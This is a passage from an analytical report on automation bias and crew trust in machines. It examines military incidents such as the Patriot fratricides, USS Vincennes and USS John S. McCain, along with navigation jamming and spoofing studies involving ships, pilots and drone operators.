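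These results are probably too encouraging, because cadets who meet an unfamiliar adviser for twelve minutes have no record of its success to make them relax. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The 1993 engine-monitoring experiment found the same pattern in missed failures. The estimate that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a crew in its sixth month with a good classifier. But real crews would also have far more at stake and far more training than five practice pictures, so even the direction of the error is a judgement.

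The experiments show that trained people don't automatically defer to an AI the first time they use one. When a force introduces a classifier, operators may even trust it too little at first and ignore correct classifications. If deference develops later, a trust survey in the first week would miss it, and so would a month-long trial.

The aircraft experiments also differ from most real work because participants had to identify each aircraft before they saw the advice, so they had always made an independent check. Operators normally see the classifier's mark as soon as an object appears. By Friday the operator was comparing only one mark in ten with the other readings, so he had no answer of his own for the other nine.

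## What happened when automated weapons and warships went wrong?

Official inquiries into accidents provide some evidence that the experiments lack, because they record what the machine displayed in real operations, what its crew believed and how long the crew had to act. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker. The Patriot batteries and both warships ran older software that followed fixed rules, not AI that learns from data.

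### Patriot, 2003

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who led the 2005 primer on air-defence command, has worked on the system since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came out of the war confident in that mode.

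On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado flew back towards its base in Kuwait. The symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew interrogated the object's IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder and got no response. The object met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

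The written statement to Parliament in Hansard (2004) lists the failure of the Tornado's IFF and Patriot's wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles among the contributory factors. The IFF had probably lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it seemed to the airmen to be working. The Patriot battery was also in a degraded mode before the Tornado appeared. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the British finding that the battery's crew therefore lacked the widest possible picture of the airspace.

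Press reports said the battery was operating "autonomously". FlightGlobal links this to the missing equipment, so the word probably meant that the battery was working alone, not that the computer initiated the launch. The Ministry wrote that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's account implies that the system was in automatic mode. It is therefore unclear whether someone ordered the launch or merely allowed it.

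It is hard to call this crew complacent, because they did make a check, and the broken IFF made the wrong identification look right. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained, and a more experienced crew might also have checked whether an anti-radiation missile was plausible there. But that crew would still have had to decide within the minute and without the data that other batteries had.

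After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. About ten days later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and hit it, killing the pilot.

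A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Brookings quotes, says instead that Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If so, the operator trusted the machine too much. In Hawley's account, nobody decided to fire, and the director was trying to be careful but didn't know, or had forgotten, what his order would set off. Hawley gives a more detailed sequence of events and explains why the launch followed the order. But he is not a neutral witness, because he thought the Army's board was wrong to recommend a reprimand for the director.

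### What the 18% means

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts the share at 25%, or three of 12, because it includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Hawley's figure better measures how often Patriot hit its own side, because it leaves that incident out. With only 11 engagements, however, the long-run share could plausibly be from about 2% to about 50%.

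The system could have produced the 18% figure while misjudging far fewer than 18% of the aircraft it saw. Brookings reports nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. A system that recognised every missile and mistook one sortie in 20,000 for a missile would have raised nine true alarms and about two false ones in that time, so about 18% of its alarms would have been false. A trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have only about a 5% chance of revealing the fault. Patriot's real error rate was probably higher than one in 20,000, because many of the 41,000 sorties would never have come near a battery. But the example shows that a classifier that almost never errs can still give a crew a dangerous share of false alarms when friends far outnumber enemies, even if it did well in tests with equal numbers of each.

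For the Army laboratory's review, Hawley's team looked for earlier causes. In 2004, they read the inquiries' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, the home of the air-defence branch, and watched crews train. Hawley found a culture of "unwarranted trust in automation", in which crews learned to react quickly, engage early and not question the system. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the training did not cover this. The Army's board criticised the training for "rote drills", and the branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since in one sense they did what the Army had trained them to do.

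The evidence about trust is weaker than the evidence about training. The general who asked for the review already thought that operators had "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley had warned of this kind of accident in a 1992 paper, so both expected the answer the review gave. The test results are more convincing because they predate the shootings and don't depend on anyone's view of what the crews were thinking.

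### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers and missiles. The inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes second by second with the crew's testimony. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives this sequence, with distances in nautical miles.

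| Time after detection | What the ship's sensors recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 minutes | A civilian transponder code, and once, briefly, a military one | An operator announced an F-14 fighter |
| About 4 minutes | Aircraft 28 miles away and closing | The captain told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| About 5 minutes | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | He held fire, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar |
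| Nearly 7 minutes | 12 to 15 miles away, still climbing | A crew member reported that it was descending |
| 7 minutes 5 seconds | About 9 miles away, above 13,000 feet | The captain decided to fire |

The missiles killed about 290 people. The captain had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. He was also directing a gun battle, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship had heeled in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. No one had answered repeated radio warnings.

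Aegis did not identify the aircraft as either an airliner or a fighter, so the common story that it recognized an airliner and the crew overruled it is wrong. The system supplied position, speed, altitude and transponder codes, and people decided what the aircraft was. A member of the crew entered the F-14 label. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify a type of aircraft. The steady climb and the civilian code fitted an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used civilian codes.

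The military code probably came from another aircraft. To query a transponder, the operator had to set the range at which the equipment picked up replies, and this setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The operator had left it on the airfield, where an F-14 may have been on the ground, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The crew also checked the flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the airliner had left 27 minutes late, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical command.

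Investigators never satisfactorily explained the report that the aircraft was descending. The Navy's medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure that an attack is coming misperceives whatever doesn't fit. Cox attributes the report to a change of track number. Two ships were tracking the airliner under different numbers, and Aegis merged the tracks and reassigned one of the numbers, 4474, to an American jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he got accurate data about the jet instead of the airliner. Ding treats this as possible but not established, and also mentions a suggestion that the crew mistook falling range figures for altitude. The crew rejected good data only if the first explanation is right. If Cox is right, they used a number that no longer referred to the airliner, and Aegis didn't warn them.

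The reviewers also disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The officer who passed it to the captain had the correct altitude on a small readout but didn't look. He said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. Crowe doubted that the altitude would have settled the matter. An unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was coming straight at the ship without answering, and he believed the captain would have treated it the same way without the F-14 label. If Crowe was right, better use of Aegis might not have saved the airliner.

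The American frigate USS Sides, which had a less advanced radar, tracked the same aircraft. Its commander saw it climb, found no sign of a fighter's radar and concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his. That assumption is probably the clearest case of over-trust in the incident. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides wasn't in a gun battle, so his correct identification doesn't show that his crew was more skilled.

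### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The McCain was approaching Singapore before dawn on 21 August 2017. Sailors steered it and set its engine power from touch-screen consoles on the bridge. At 4:36 the captain had the steering switched from its normal computer-assisted mode to backup manual. In that mode, any steering station could take control without permission from the station in control, as Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau explains in *Safety Investigation into Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018).

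At about 5:19, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor, at a console called the lee helm, to take over the engines. In the process, a sailor accidentally transferred control of the steering to the lee helm as well. At about 5:21, the helmsman found that he no longer controlled the rudder and reported a loss of steering. The steering worked throughout. But the ship needed right rudder to hold its course against the current, and nobody was now applying it, so the ship began to turn left.

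The transfer had also separated the controls for the two propellers. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller, which made the ship turn left faster. Steering then passed to a station at the stern, and the rudder briefly swung 33 degrees to the left. The Singapore investigators describe the swing as a deliberate test of the steering, while the American investigators call it inadvertent. The crew had regained control and almost stopped the turn when the tanker *Alnic MC* struck, just before 5:24. Ten sailors died in or near their bunks below the waterline, and 48 more were injured.

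The crew had less than three minutes from the report of lost steering, and they spent that time responding to a failure that had not happened. PassageMaker reprints the 27 findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), including that pressing an emergency button on the console would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports that the NTSB concluded the crew could still have avoided the tanker half a minute before impact.

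The crew's written procedures also did not explain how to transfer control, and the training had not ensured that sailors could do it. Many on the bridge were acutely tired. The sailor at the lee helm was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

The Navy's 2017 report, which gCaptain (2017) published in summary, attributed the collision mainly to complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures. Complacency doesn't describe the helmsman well, since he noticed within about a minute that his wheel had stopped working. The NTSB's report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It listed the use of backup manual mode as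 a contributing factor.

The McCain was therefore in backup mode even though its main system was working. Ding reports that the captain had got used to backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. His distrust of the automation was understandable, but the simpler mode he preferred lacked a safeguard that the normal mode had.

### Did the developers cause the accidents?

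Ding argues that accident inquiries start too late in a system's history and miss problems that arise while its software is being developed. The Pentagon has mostly bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor writes the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the software. Operators have little say until the testing stage, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding thinks this leads to accidents because awkward displays don't get fixed, developers don't learn how crews will really use the system, and testers find faults that nobody corrects.

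In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The failure was silent and had little to do with the crew's attention or trust.

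Ding sets his theory against two older ones. Normal accidents theory holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. The theory of high-reliability organisations holds that a well-run, experienced organisation can prevent them. Ding says both neglect the years before a system enters service. Official reports do too. He counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Navy's report on the Vincennes, but none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

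He also sets a fair test, under which an accident would strongly support his theory if it came from a known weakness that training could not have fixed and that did not simply make the system more complex. Dhahran comes close to meeting it, but his main cases do less well.

On the Vincennes, an operator had to compare altitude readings taken at different times to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in combat on ships with similar systems, recalls arguing unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this directly. After the shooting, Crowe recommended considering such a display. This is good evidence that the design made the error easier, although Jaffe is recalling his own dispute decades later. But if Crowe was right that altitude would not have changed the decision, the indicator would not have changed it either.

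Testers knew about Patriot's misclassification and the developers didn't correct it, as Ding's theory predicts, but the Army could also have told its crews about it. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much in the time they had, whereas Hawley considers expertise essential to using such a system safely. Ding is probably right about the Tornado, because experience could not have repaired the IFF or delivered the missing communications equipment. But he is probably wrong about the F/A-18, because a director who had practised with launchers on standby might well have remembered what "ready" would do.

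In the McCain case, the NTSB agreed that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, and Ding notes that the developers never consulted the Navy's human factors specialists. But gCaptain reports that the system had run for years without a major incident because sailors found ways to cope with it. Since the flaw had been there for years, it can explain why one slip was so dangerous but not why the collision happened on that ship that morning. Fatigue, a borrowed sailor and a last-minute change of controls in a crowded strait explain that better.

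Ding's choice of cases is also a problem. He compares three accidents involving waterfall software with one success, a flight-planning tool that the Air Force's Kessel Run team built with constant feedback from users. The tool helped schedule the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and when it became overloaded, the team repaired it within 12 hours. But an airlift planner is very different from a missile system, and nobody was trying to deceive it. If nearly all military software of the period was built with the waterfall method, nearly all accidents would involve that method whether or not it caused them. To test the theory, he would need accident rates for comparable systems built each way.

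Ding has shown that these inquiries left out decisions that mattered, but not that those decisions mattered more than the operators' psychology. It may not be possible to separate the two, since a confusing display causes harm by confusing the person using it.

### Would less trust have helped?

Only one of these four accidents works well as a warning against trusting machines, although commentators often group them together as such. Even in that case, the crew had few ways to act on the lesson.

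| Incident | What went wrong | Would doubting the machine have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The system labelled an aircraft as a missile | Perhaps, if the crew could have found other information within a minute |
| F/A-18 | The system showed a false missile and fired when a launcher became ready | Not on Hawley's account, because commanders had already arranged a second look |
| Vincennes | The crew mislabelled the aircraft and reported a descent | No. The altitude data were right |
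| McCain | Steering control moved to another console | No. The steering worked |

General warnings about over-trust could even have made the last two worse. The officer on the Vincennes who relied on his colleagues needed to give the machine's altitude reading more weight. The McCain's crew needed to know that when a wheel stops responding, another station may have taken control. In the F/A-18 case, the director needed to know which mode his batteries were in, and he could not have learned that from being wary of machines in general.

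An air-defence crew with an AI classifier could make any of these mistakes. It could believe a wrong classification, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. It could misreport a correct one while shouting over a busy circuit, or ready its launchers without realising that the software would then fire. Experiments on trust, like those with cadets, are mainly relevant to the first mistake.

### What famous accidents cannot show

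We can't tell from the inquiries whether automation made such accidents more or less common, because nobody convenes a board when a crew rightly follows a machine or an operator catches its error in time. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls between Patriots and friendly aircraft in 1991, but nobody counted them systematically. Without knowing how often crews caught the system's mistakes, we can't say whether the crews of 2003 trusted it more than usual or were just unlucky.

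Hindsight also makes the right choice look easier than it was. The Army's board decided that the Patriot director had enough information to abort the missile after launch, but its members already knew that the target was an F/A-18. Evidence from before an accident is less open to this bias. Examples include Hawley's 1992 paper and the interviews that government auditors had finished by March 1988 about weaknesses in Aegis testing. Even this evidence is selective, though, because people mainly remember the warnings that came true.

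Memory is a poor guide to what a crew saw. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the claim that the airliner was descending. Crowe at first told the public that it had been diving outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported, and only the investigation corrected him. If the ship had kept no tapes, the descent might have remained the accepted account. Investigators of an AI failure would need more than tapes. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, investigators could read the rules it used to recognise missiles and judge them too broad. A classifier trained on examples has no such list of rules, so investigators would need a record of its inputs and the exact version of the model to reproduce its mistake.

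The response to one accident can also make the opposite accident more likely. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the Navy revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. The captain of the Vincennes was working under those rules when his ship shot down an Iranian airliner 14 months later. After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval, though no more came after the order.

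## What do crews do when navigation or data links are jammed?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 knew that their communications equipment was missing. A crew that loses satellite navigation to jamming usually knows it too, because the receiver shows no position, and the crew then has to switch to another method. During spoofing, the receiver still shows a position that looks normal, so someone first has to notice that it is false. INTERTANKO's *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), a guide from the tanker owners' association, gives navigators separate advice on detecting interference and on responding to it.

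Jamming doesn't always look like a loss of signal, however. According to The Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*, a jammed ship's display may freeze or show an estimated position that grows less accurate. Bridge systems pass positions to one another, so a second screen that agrees with the first may only be repeating it. Jamming can also trigger too many warnings. In live trials, losing GPS set off alarms on several bridge systems in quick succession, which briefly overwhelmed the mariners, who had to work out that the alarms had one cause.

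Spoofing is easy to spot when the reported position jumps 30 miles in a few seconds. A slow drift is much harder to notice because it can look like the effect of an ocean current. In a demonstration in the Mediterranean, researchers used false signals to take control of a 65-metre yacht.

### The *Royal Majesty*

One of the best-documented cases of a crew following a wrong position was caused by a loose cable rather than enemy action. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna began to fail about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. This estimate did not allow for the wind and sea, which were slowly pushing the ship west. At 10:25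 the next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost income came to about $7 million.

The receiver signaled the change only with a one-second chirp and the letters "SOL" and "DR", which stayed on its small screen for the rest of the voyage. It could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers knew what the letters meant. They read the ship's coordinates from the same screen every hour, but testified that they had not seen the letters.

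The autopilot had a much louder alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent while the ship drifted. Earlier GPS faults had usually set this alarm off, so the officers had some reason to think silence meant the GPS was working.

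The fault lasted about 33 hours, during which each of the three watch officers was on duty three times. They had several other ways to discover it.

| Check | What the officers did | What it could have told them |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system using stations on land | Did not compare it properly with GPS | The ship's true position |
| Hourly position on the chart | Copied it from the GPS | Nothing new |
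| Depth alarm | Left it at zero, the harbour setting, instead of 3 metres | That the water was too shallow, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding |
| Radar | Used one set, on its 6-mile range | That Nantucket was close, if set to 12 miles |
| First buoy of the traffic lane | Accepted a radar echo without seeing the buoy | That the echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles away |
| Second buoy | Told the captain they had seen it, when they had not | That the ship was probably outside the lane |
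| Lookouts | Took no action on reports of unexpected lights and discoloured water | That land and shoals were near |

The officer who reported the second buoy said he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He trusted the GPS even though he had not seen the buoy, which is automation bias. The earlier failure to compare GPS with Loran-C was complacency. The term fits better here than it did for the helmsman of the *McCain*, because seamen had a long-standing rule against relying on one source of position. The company made that rule easier to neglect by requiring a position check at least every 30 minutes without requiring a second source. The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on automation, but also their training, the bridge system's design and the procedures for using it.

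If the ship drifted steadily, it moved about half a mile off its track every hour. Near Bermuda, the officers expected GPS and Loran-C to agree within a mile, so a comparison should have revealed the fault after about two hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them a mile apart. But at 5 p.m. they should have been about 14 miles apart, so his account is hard to believe. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

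The same arithmetic shows how much time an independent check can give a crew. Let *v* be the speed at which the ship drifts off its track, *e* the largest difference that officers normally see between two working systems, and *H* the distance from the track to the nearest danger. The error stands out once it exceeds *e*, and the time left to act is then

(*H* − *e*) ÷ *v*.

With 17 miles of room, a normal difference of one mile and a drift of half a knot, the crew has 32 hours after the drift exceeds the normal difference. With rocks 300 metres from the track, a normal difference of 200 metres and a drift of one knot, it has about three minutes. A slower drift takes longer to show but leaves more time afterwards, as long as somebody keeps making the comparison.

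### Bridge crews in simulators

Crews notice false positions much sooner when they are already fixing their position by eye. In *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions* (Castro, Conceição and Campaniço Cavaleiro, 2022), six Portuguese Navy bridge teams, 42 people in all, brought a simulated ship into Lisbon. ("PNT" stands for positioning, navigation and timing.) The satellite position was correct on the first leg and false, or "spoofed", on the second, and the signal was jammed on the remaining legs. Five teams detected the spoofing within three minutes, and three of those detected both the spoofing and the jamming immediately. The sixth team took nine minutes to detect the spoofing, long enough for a ship at ten knots to travel one and a half nautical miles.

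Teams did not always keep the ship on its track after noticing the problem. On average they strayed further during the interference, sometimes by several hundred yards, although three teams did as well as before or better. In the two best teams, the operator of the electronic chart kept using it by entering positions that colleagues had worked out from landmarks. In other teams, the operator often gave up on the chart or left it entirely. Some teams also kept using radar and ship-tracking data that depended on satellites, even though they had correctly identified this dependence in a questionnaire. Castro and colleagues suggest that habit or concentration on the task may have kept them from using what they knew.

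The two best teams had also completed a full training programme most recently, which Castro and colleagues consider convincing evidence that training helps. It probably does, but they compared only six teams on many measures, and some of those measures would separate the best two teams from the rest by chance. The operators' trust in automation did not differ between the best two teams and the rest.

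An officer alone on watch may do far worse. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), 60 seafarers with at least a year at sea each kept watch on a simulated ship under autopilot while filling in paperwork. The fault was in the gyrocompass, which measures heading, not in the satellite signal. The ship turned off course by one degree a minute. The main display still showed the original heading, but a second gyrocompass showed the true one. An alarm sounded after 12.5 minutes because the ship had strayed too far from its track, and the exercise ended five minutes later.

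Only 18 of the 60 recognised the fault, nine of them before the alarm. The fastest took more than six and a half minutes. The alarm helped at most nine of the 51 people who had not yet noticed. It may have been easy to dismiss, because the researchers sounded other alarms every five minutes to imitate a real bridge.

The type of fault alone cannot explain such a large difference between the two experiments. The Portuguese teams had about seven people each, and their task was to keep establishing the ship's position. The lone officers had paperwork to do and an autopilot that seemed to be steering correctly. This result fits Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that people miss failures when they have other tasks. It suggests that, for a military crew, the number of people fixing the position by independent means matters more than the number looking at the display.

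Warning crews beforehand also helps. *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 61 certificated seafarers navigated a simulated passage of the Istanbul Strait that included a spoofing attack. Some had received a briefing on cyber threats and the rest a routine one. Those with the cyber briefing relied less on the main electronic display, made more independent checks and completed more safe passages. But they had the briefing just before the exercise, and a crew briefed months before its first false signal may be less suspicious.

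Some published detection rates come from models built on experts' judgements rather than from observing crews, so planners should not treat them as measured rates. For example, *Analysis of human reliability in detecting GPS spoofing on ECDIS* (2025) estimates that officers using an electronic chart in congested waters would detect spoofing 67% of the time. *Improvement of ship operator reliability*, whose figure is also modelled, puts reliability during a spoofing attack in coastal navigation at 97%. The two estimates concern different situations, but the first implies about 33 failures in 100 attacks and the second about three.

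### Pilots with false readings and false alarms

Pilots can react quickly to a false reading without understanding it. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft with three sets of false readings and no warning. They took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond, with beginners averaging 52.3 seconds and the most advanced students 42.0. The advanced students were faster even though they were somewhat more confident in GPS.

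The students seem to have first suspected a failed instrument in every scenario. Durieux and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of awareness of spoofing, but the simulation also encouraged it. Two of the three scenarios falsified the airspeed, which an aircraft normally measures from air pressure, not from satellites, so it was sensible for a student who saw the airspeed fall to zero to suspect the instrument. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how student pilots handle contradictory instruments than of how they handle spoofing.

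The simulator also made detection easier than it might be in the air, because the researchers could not falsify the moving map, which showed the aircraft's true position throughout. But the students had no air traffic controller to tell them they were off course. The researchers report that experience strongly affected response time, but the threshold they give for their statistical test does not fit a comparison of three groups with 30 people. The ten-second difference may be real, but it needs another test.

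False alarms create a different problem, because the crew has to decide whether to obey a system meant to save their lives. In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues had 30 Airbus A320 pilots fly a simulator while false signals affected their landing guidance, terrain alarm and collision-warning system. The pilots knew the study was about cyber-attacks, but not what would happen or when.

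When the terrain alarm sounded during the approach, 20 of the 30 pilots broke off the landing, most almost at once. Many said they had followed procedure. The other 10 landed, seven because they recognised the alarm as false. Of the 20 who broke off, 11 switched the alarm system off before trying again. The fast, well-drilled response kept the aircraft safe, but it would let an attacker reliably disrupt a landing.

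The false collision warnings caused more trouble. Pilots usually obeyed several instructions to climb or descend before limiting the system to advisory messages, and 11 eventually turned it off. Two returned to their departure airport. Across the terrain and collision scenarios, pilots switched off the attacked system in 23 of 60 cases (38%).

Switching off an alarm that keeps giving false warnings is often reasonable, and several pilots were sure of their position in good weather. But with the alarm off, they would get no warning from it of a real mountain or aircraft later in the flight. An air-defence crew could face the same choice. An enemy who cannot make the classifier mark a drone as friendly might still trigger so many false alarms that the crew turns the classifier off and loses its help in recognising the next real attack.

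### Drone crews

Operators of drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), can check a reported position by comparing the map with what the drone's camera shows. Many ships' officers have no such independent check at night or far from land. If the map puts the drone over a motorway junction and the camera shows a beach, the reported position is probably wrong. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) proposes using this comparison to support automatic spoofing detection, which is still unreliable.

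In an experiment with this method at Duke University, 36 people supervised three simulated drones in one 18-minute session and six in another. They also had to steer the drones around hazards and count road junctions. Software warned them of possible spoofing 10 to 20 seconds after each attack, but 7 of each person's 15 warnings were false. Participants correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. Twelve of the 36 lost at least one drone.

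A warning always identified the drone to check, so these people did not have to notice the spoofing unaided. The false signals also turned the drones by at least 30 degrees, which is much easier to see than a slow drift. The 78% therefore measures how well people check a warning, and it is not a reasonable estimate for a crew that receives none.

The usefulness of such checks also depends on what share of warnings are real. In the experiment, slightly more than half were real, so about 85% of the drones that people judged to be under attack really were. If only 50 of 1,000 warnings were real, operators with the same accuracy would catch 39 of the 50 attacks but also mistake 152 of the 950 false alarms for attacks. Only about one in five of the drones they judged to be under attack really would be. If they sent all of those drones home, they would save 39 drones but abandon 152 missions unnecessarily.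 Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much losing a drone matters compared with abandoning a mission.

Supervising six drones instead of three did not make people significantly worse at judging the warnings, but average damage from hazards rose from 9.6 to 31.4 points. They seem to have kept up with the task that came with warnings and neglected steering, which had none. A test that scored only spoofing detection would have missed the added damage.

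The method also needs recognisable features on the ground. Participants relied most often on distinctive road patterns, which gave the best results, with 86% of decisions correct. The operator would have little or nothing to compare with the map over sea or unbroken forest, or if jamming also cut the video link.

Crews in Ukraine have lost control links as well as satellite navigation to jamming. When jamming breaks the link, the pilot usually sees the picture break up and knows at once what has happened. But he cannot take over by hand, because the drone no longer receives his commands. Unless the link returns, he can only make changes for the next flight, such as using a different frequency, route or type of drone.

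Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. This is the most widely quoted figure for Ukrainian drone losses. Their account relied heavily on Ukrainian sources, and the figure covers losses from every cause, so it doesn't show how many drones were lost to jamming. Calculating the risk to a single drone would also require the number of flights.

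The best-known change is to control the drone through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind it, which leaves no radio link to jam. Russian crews were using such drones in 2024, and Ukrainian crews followed. The fibre can snag or break, and its weight limits what the drone can carry. Another is to use onboard software that guides the drone after it loses the link. Both require new equipment, so drone crews take far longer to adapt than a bridge team takes to start navigating by landmarks.

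### Interference in civil traffic

Civil crews now encounter real interference, but accidents are hard to attribute to it. In June 2025 the tanker *Front Eagle* collided with another tanker near the Strait of Hormuz. In *When tankers collide*, an article for the network-equipment company Adtran, Biran reports that the ship transmitted impossible positions on the night of 15 June, shortly before the collision, including a jump of dozens of miles in seconds. Biran also cites a Financial Times analysis that found sudden jumps in the positions of at least 170 ships passing through the strait within two hours.

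The jumps are good evidence that there was interference in the area, but not that it caused the collision. A position that moves dozens of miles in seconds is unlikely to mislead an officer who is watching it, and officers can use radar and their own eyes to avoid other ships. Interference could still have contributed by distracting the crew or corrupting their information about nearby ships. To find out, investigators would need to know what the displays on both bridges showed and what the officers were doing.

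Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flew into a 9,950-foot ridge in the Capitan Mountains of New Mexico, killing all four people on board. *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the armed forces were conducting high-powered GPS-jamming exercises at the nearby White Sands Missile Range at the time. The NTSB's preliminary report, issued in August, describes an abrupt loss of GPS associated with the testing. It gives no probable cause, and the investigation was still open in November.

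Lisa Dyer, who directs the GPS Innovation Alliance, said that pilots in the area, including the pilot of the air ambulance, had told air traffic control about the jamming. She also described reports in an American aviation safety database. In some, the authorities had not warned pilots about the tests. In others, pilots had been warned, but so many of their systems malfunctioned that they hoped controllers would ask the testers to stop. Her organisation campaigns to protect GPS and wants a larger test range, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such cases. The reports show that the problem occurs, but she did not say how many flights were affected, so a rate cannot be calculated from her account.

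If Dyer's account is right, the air ambulance pilot knew about the jamming before the crash. Investigators therefore need to establish what other means of navigation he had, how much work it took to switch to them at night over mountains, and whether he had time. If jamming did contribute, better detection would probably not have saved the aircraft.

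## Can a small staff carry on when its AI goes down?

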